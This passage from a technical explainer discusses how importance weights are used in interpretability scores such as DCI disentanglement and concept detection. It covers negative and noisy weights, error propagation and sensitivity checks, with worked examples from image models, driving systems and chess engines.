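A unit's score D_i is 1 if the unit matters for only one property and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is Σ ρ_i D_i, where ρ_i is unit i's share of the total importance in R. Eastwood and Williams chose this weighting because some units may be "dead", carrying almost no information about any property. A plain mean would give dead units' scores as much weight as those of useful units.

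They report the score of every unit, so it is possible to compare their weighted averages with plain means. These are the results for random forests, a nonlinear kind of regression model:

| Model | Plain mean | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| VAE | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| InfoGAN | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Principal components | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The first three are neural networks that learn to generate images. InfoGAN moves from third place to first because three of its ten units are nearly dead and have low scores. With linear regression, both averages give the same order and put InfoGAN first. Weighting can thus reverse a ranking of real networks in some cases, though the top three are close and each model was trained only once for the comparison.

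These weights come from the regression model, not from the networks' behaviour, and they apply to units rather than concepts. The accuracy of predicting the properties is much closer to a detection score, and Eastwood and Williams average it with a plain mean. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) do the same in *DCI-ES*, which extends the framework. According to *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018), a rival measure uses a plain mean for disentanglement as well, and the scores of individual units are easier to compare across measures than the overall averages.

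When two models have similar average prediction errors, a small change in the weights may reverse their ranking. With linear regression, β-VAE had a lower average error than VAE (0.35 against 0.37), but a higher error for the horizontal angle (0.80 against 0.61). If the horizontal angle got more than 27% of the weight for a particular task, instead of an equal share of 20%, and the other factors split the rest equally, VAE would have the lower average error. β-VAE's lead is so small that converting the errors to R² also reverses it, with VAE ahead by 0.83 to 0.82 under equal weights.

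Other studies bring importance in at a different point:

- *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) checks whether the concepts that contribute most to a classifier's answer are really in the image. This is weighting with a cutoff, since the top few concepts count fully and the rest not at all. The single most important concept was present in only about 55% of correctly classified images, and in 49% of all test images.
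- *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) can replace each unit's activation with a relevance score before testing for concepts. The relevance score traces a class output back to the unit, so it reflects both what the unit detects and how later layers use it. This avoids the need for separate weights, but a low result could then mean either that the network represents the concept poorly or that it doesn't use it.

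Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, compare importances directly, without detection scores. They wanted to know whether driving systems rely on the same parts of a scene in real and simulated images. They altered each image just enough to push the system's output towards a target, then recorded how much each part of the image had changed. A separate network labelled the parts as one of 19 concepts, such as road, building or sky. On a 16 × 16 grid, the importance of concept k is

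c_k = total change in cells labelled k / number of cells labelled k.

The 19 values form a concept-importance vector. The distance between two vectors is the average squared difference between their entries.

They applied this to 2,126 pairs of real and simulated images and three fixed systems, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. In simulated images, the steering system relied more on terrain, walls and sky and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings than in real ones. The largest average changes were +0.0097 for terrain and −0.0090 for traffic signs. The other two systems also relied less on buildings.

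If these changes are real, weights measured in a simulator may be wrong for detection scores from real images, even for the same network. The steering result is the least certain. In a sample of 50 simulated images, the altered images typically left the steering output 0.40 away from its target, while the tolerance was 0.08. The other two systems came within 0.01 of theirs. Safaei and colleagues also note that the results can vary with the random seed, and that labelling errors can look like changes in importance.

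Their formula divides by area, which also affects the weights. Suppose road fills 100 cells with an average change of 0.01, and a traffic sign fills 2 cells with an average change of 0.05. The sign is five times as important per cell, but the road accounts for ten times as much of the total change. For a weighted richness score, the total is better for describing overall behaviour, and the average is better if rare concepts should count in full when they occur.

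### Negative and noisy weights

Some importance measures need adjusting before they can serve as weights. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), a concept's importance is the network's loss after switching the concept's values between images, divided by its original loss. A concept that contributes nothing therefore has an importance of about 1, not 0. If four concepts have ratios of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, the two useless ones would get 32% of the weight. Subtracting 1 from each ratio first reduces their share to zero and gives the most important concept 91%.

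Importance weights can also be negative. For example, one concept might have a detection score of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and another a score of 0.2 and a weight of −1. The weighted score is then (1.8 − 0.2) / 1 = 1.6, although neither detection score exceeds 1. As the sum of the weights approaches zero, the weighted score can become arbitrarily large.

A negative importance may be real if the weights measure performance. For example, the coat-and-dress classifier relied on a handwritten digit that caused errors on some test images. Removing the digit could improve accuracy on those images, which would give the classifier's most influential concept a negative weight. Measuring the size of the change in the output instead avoids negative weights.

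Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a concept raises the output by 10 for half the inputs and lowers it by 10 for the other half, its average effect is 0, even though it affects every output. Eastwood and colleagues point out this problem and suggest averaging absolute values instead. This is usually the right choice for a score meant to measure how much the network uses a concept.

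However, taking absolute values turns measurement noise into weight. The Elo drop for five dark-square pawns was 1.8 ± 3.3, so another set of games could easily give a negative value. If the margin is a 95% interval, as is usual in reports of engine matches, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Suppose a list has these six concepts and 166 others that don't affect play, all measured with this error. Setting negative estimates to zero would give the 166 an average of 0.68 Elo points each, or 113 points together, which is 57% of the total weight. Taking absolute values would give them 73%.

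Keeping the negative estimates avoids this bias, because positive and negative errors tend to cancel. But keeping them is safe only if the total weight is well above zero. Playing more games also helps, but halving the standard error takes four times as many games. For a long list of concepts, it may be better to measure the importance of groups, which are fewer and likely to have larger effects than single concepts.

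### Errors and sensitivity checks

A weighted score has errors from both the detection scores and the weights. For two networks with shared weights and independent errors, the variance of the gap is approximately

Var(D_w) ≈ Σ p_c² Var(d_c) + Σ [(d_c − D_w) / Σ w]² Var(w_c).

Errors in the detection scores and in the weights both add uncertainty to the overall gap. If the detection scores are all equally precise, their weighted mean is as noisy as a plain mean of n_eff scores, so with the Elo weights, the weighted mean of six scores would be about as noisy as a plain mean of four. An error in a concept's weight matters most when the gap on that concept is far from the overall gap.

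In the example with A and B, suppose the standard error is 0.04 for every detection score and 0.05 for every weight. With B's weights, the gap is −0.31 with a standard error of 0.07, so B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. About 70% of the gap's variance comes from the weights. With the average of the two sets of weights and the same errors, the gap is −0.045 with a standard error of 0.05, which is too uncertain to support a ranking.

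This formula covers only random error, so the choice of whose weights to use needs a separate check. The simplest is to report each network's score under each set of weights, as in the table for A and B. Another is to find the weight at which the ranking changes. If mate threats have a share x of the weight and the other three concepts divide the rest equally, A scores 0.8 − 0.6x and B scores 0.5 + 0.4x. B leads when x exceeds 30%, which is only slightly more than the 25% mate threats get under equal weights. Moving 14% of the way from equal weights to B's weights is also enough to put B ahead.

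Leaving out one concept at a time shows whether the result depends on any single concept. With B's weights, dropping mate threats changes the scores from 0.43 and 0.74 to 0.775 and 0.50, so B's lead depends on that concept. Dropping any of the others leaves B ahead.

If researchers have no good reason to prefer particular weights, they can draw many sets at random and count how often each network leads. When every way of dividing the weight among the four concepts is equally likely, A leads in 65% of cases and B in 35%. Because the result depends so much on the weights, it is better to report each concept separately, showing that A is ahead on three concepts and B is far ahead on mate threats.
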